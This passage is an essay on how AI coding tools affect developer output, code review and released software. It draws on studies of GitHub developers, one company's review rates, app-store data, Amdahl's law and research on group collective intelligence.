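Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by about half. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary ones, the measured saving is 5%. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, which would fit the rise in models' scores, but it can't tell from its trial how much more.

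### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured three stages of the developers' work: commits, which are saved sets of changes; pull requests, which propose changes that colleagues can review before accepting them into a shared program; and releases, which are packaged versions for users. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers working at the same time might have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

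The table shows the estimated increases about six months after adoption.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that the developer supervises | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

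Demirer and colleagues add up the estimates for the three kinds of tool and get increases of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. No single group of developers showed the 180% increase, because the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two come from later users. The 30% figure excludes agents that work alone because they cannot publish releases themselves, although some of their code presumably ends up in releases.

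The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people may pick up a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if all of that came from timing, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

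Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The researchers think the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them.

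They also conclude that users did not gain from a better choice of niche apps, but this doesn't follow from the figures. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have reached ten ratings.

### Who checks the code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. (This figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

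Not all of that increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. Two other methods compared developers only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI. These gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, and they are much more certain of the effect's direction than of its size.

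The same tools also helped much more in newer projects than in older ones. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, while the estimate for older projects was 12%, which could be due to chance. The model's benchmark score would have been the same in both cases. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

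Meanwhile, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to check but only 1.5 times as many people checking them. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. With the larger total, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, though the number they commented on rose.

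He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks cover only the short term, so they would miss code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

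*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A group called "fleet operators" had much lower review rates. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

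One person's higher output can also create work for other people. Scientific American reports that some engineers have to help colleagues finish incomplete programs made with AI, and that low-quality AI submissions take up the time of people who run open-source projects. If a developer saves five hours but two colleagues each spend three more hours on the result, the team loses an hour even though the developer's own output looks better.

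For the same reason, a machine's best answer isn't always its most useful one. Liu argues that in legal or engineering work, a slightly worse answer that includes its evidence may be more useful than a better one that is hard to check. A law firm might prefer a draft with a few clumsy paragraphs and exact page references to a polished draft whose sources would take a lawyer hours to find.

### When machines do the whole job

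In the hotel-review experiment, an employer who cared only about accuracy should have let the AI decide alone. The AI's score of 73% would then have been the whole system's score. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, human involvement tended to make results worse on tasks where the AI outperformed people. Machines will overtake people at more tasks as they improve, so measuring the machine may become more informative about the system's performance.

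Some work is already moving in that direction. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing as well as the writing, and some changes could go through without human review. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it, so the figure is weak evidence of how much Claude could do alone. But such a rapid rise would be important even if the exact share were wrong.

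According to Amdahl's law, the remaining work limits the overall speedup. If Claude's 26% had previously taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and the other work took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 90%, research would go ten times as fast.

The strongest reply to the evidence on bottlenecks is that all of it comes from machines that can do only part of the work. If a machine did every task better and more cheaply than people, it could also plan the product, review the code and find customers, so no stage would have to wait for a person. Someone can accept every result from these studies and still expect such a machine.

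This reply gives more reason to measure the range of a machine's abilities than its best scores, because one missing ability can delay the rest of the work. It doesn't help a firm decide how to use today's machines, which can do only part of the work. Even when a machine could replace people, a firm may keep them in the process because the law requires it or customers want it.

### Temporary and lasting bottlenecks

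Whether a human stage keeps limiting output depends partly on whether more machine work can make up for a shortage of human work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the code that arrives at a stage and the human effort applied there. In their model, if the previous stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

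[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 and the next stage produces 1.54 times as much. Putting that result back into the formula for each later stage gives an increase of about 9% in releases, close to the measured 10%. If A were infinite, so that code cost nothing and never ran out, the next stage would produce 1.59 times as much, and releases would still rise by only about 9%.

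Releases rose by 20% among users of supervised agents, so in this model the agents must also have helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the bottleneck is moving and may shrink. The evidence is mixed, though, because users of Anthropic's Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The model is also very simple. It has two adjustable numbers, which Demirer and colleagues chose to fit five results, and it assumes that developers don't shift time from writing code to checking it.

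A bottleneck may be temporary, lasting only until people have reorganised their work. One comparison, made by He and colleagues, is with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had also changed their procedures and trained their staff. If AI follows the same pattern, a firm's results should keep improving even while it uses the same model. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI. But Demirer and colleagues found no such growth among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change.

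A bottleneck may also be temporary because the next model can do the work causing it, in which case results should rise when a new model comes out. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and Demirer et al. credit the better model rather than users' learning. He et al. tried to separate these two explanations at their company and could not. When they tested for an effect in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those for the real releases. The machine's ability is a good guide to the firm's results only if better models, rather than learning, explain the gains.

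A firm could separate them by keeping some developers on an old model for a year while others received each new one. It could also randomly assign pull requests to human or AI reviewers, then count the defects in each group over the following year. Human review would be a bottleneck the firm could remove if the AI-reviewed code had no more defects, but if it had many more, the bottleneck would last at least until models improved.

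If final output stayed level through several generations of better models, even after firms had reorganised, that would be evidence of a lasting bottleneck. Customers' time is a plausible bottleneck of this kind. The day has a fixed length however fast programming becomes, so people may never spend many more hours using software, although they could use better software in the same hours.

### Measuring the intelligence of a group

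If a machine's score doesn't reliably predict a team's results, one could try to measure the team's ability directly. The organisational psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported a way to do this in 2010. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, factor analysis, the method used to find g in individuals, gave a single factor that accounted for about 43% of the variation. They called this factor c, for collective intelligence.

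Surprisingly, c was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence scores of a group's members. Groups had a higher c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one person dominated the conversation. If this is right, adding a brilliant member, human or machine, may do less for a group than improving how its members work together.

Later studies disagree about both the factor and its causes. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined data from 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skills did. Two of the researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the 2010 study.

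Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking did not help. That year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether a general factor existed. For example, scores on unrelated tasks could rise and fall together because some groups made little effort on any of them.

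Even if c is real, someone has to choose the tasks. Factor analysis calculates each task's weight from the correlations between tasks, so researchers don't set the weights directly, but they still affect them by choosing which tasks to include. In an invented example, researchers use two word tasks and one planning task. Groups' scores on the word tasks correlate at 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with planning. The main factor then gives each word task about 39% of the weight and planning 22%. If the researchers had instead used one word task and two planning tasks, with correlations of 0.6 between the planning tasks and 0.2 between each of them and the word task, planning would have had 78% of the weight in total. A team that is good with words and bad at planning would score above average on the first set of tasks and below average on the second.

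Real groups differ in this way too. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that closely connected groups do best on easy problems, because a good solution spreads quickly. On hard problems with many tempting but mediocre solutions, groups do better when each member talks to only a few others, because they keep exploring different ideas for longer. Which kind of group scores higher on a test would therefore depend on how hard its problems are.

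The factor also describes only how groups differ. If an AI tool raised every group's score on every task by ten points, the correlations and the ranking would stay the same, so an analysis of the new scores alone would not reveal the improvement. To tell whether the tool helped, researchers would have to compare scores on the same tasks with and without it, and decide how much each task should count.
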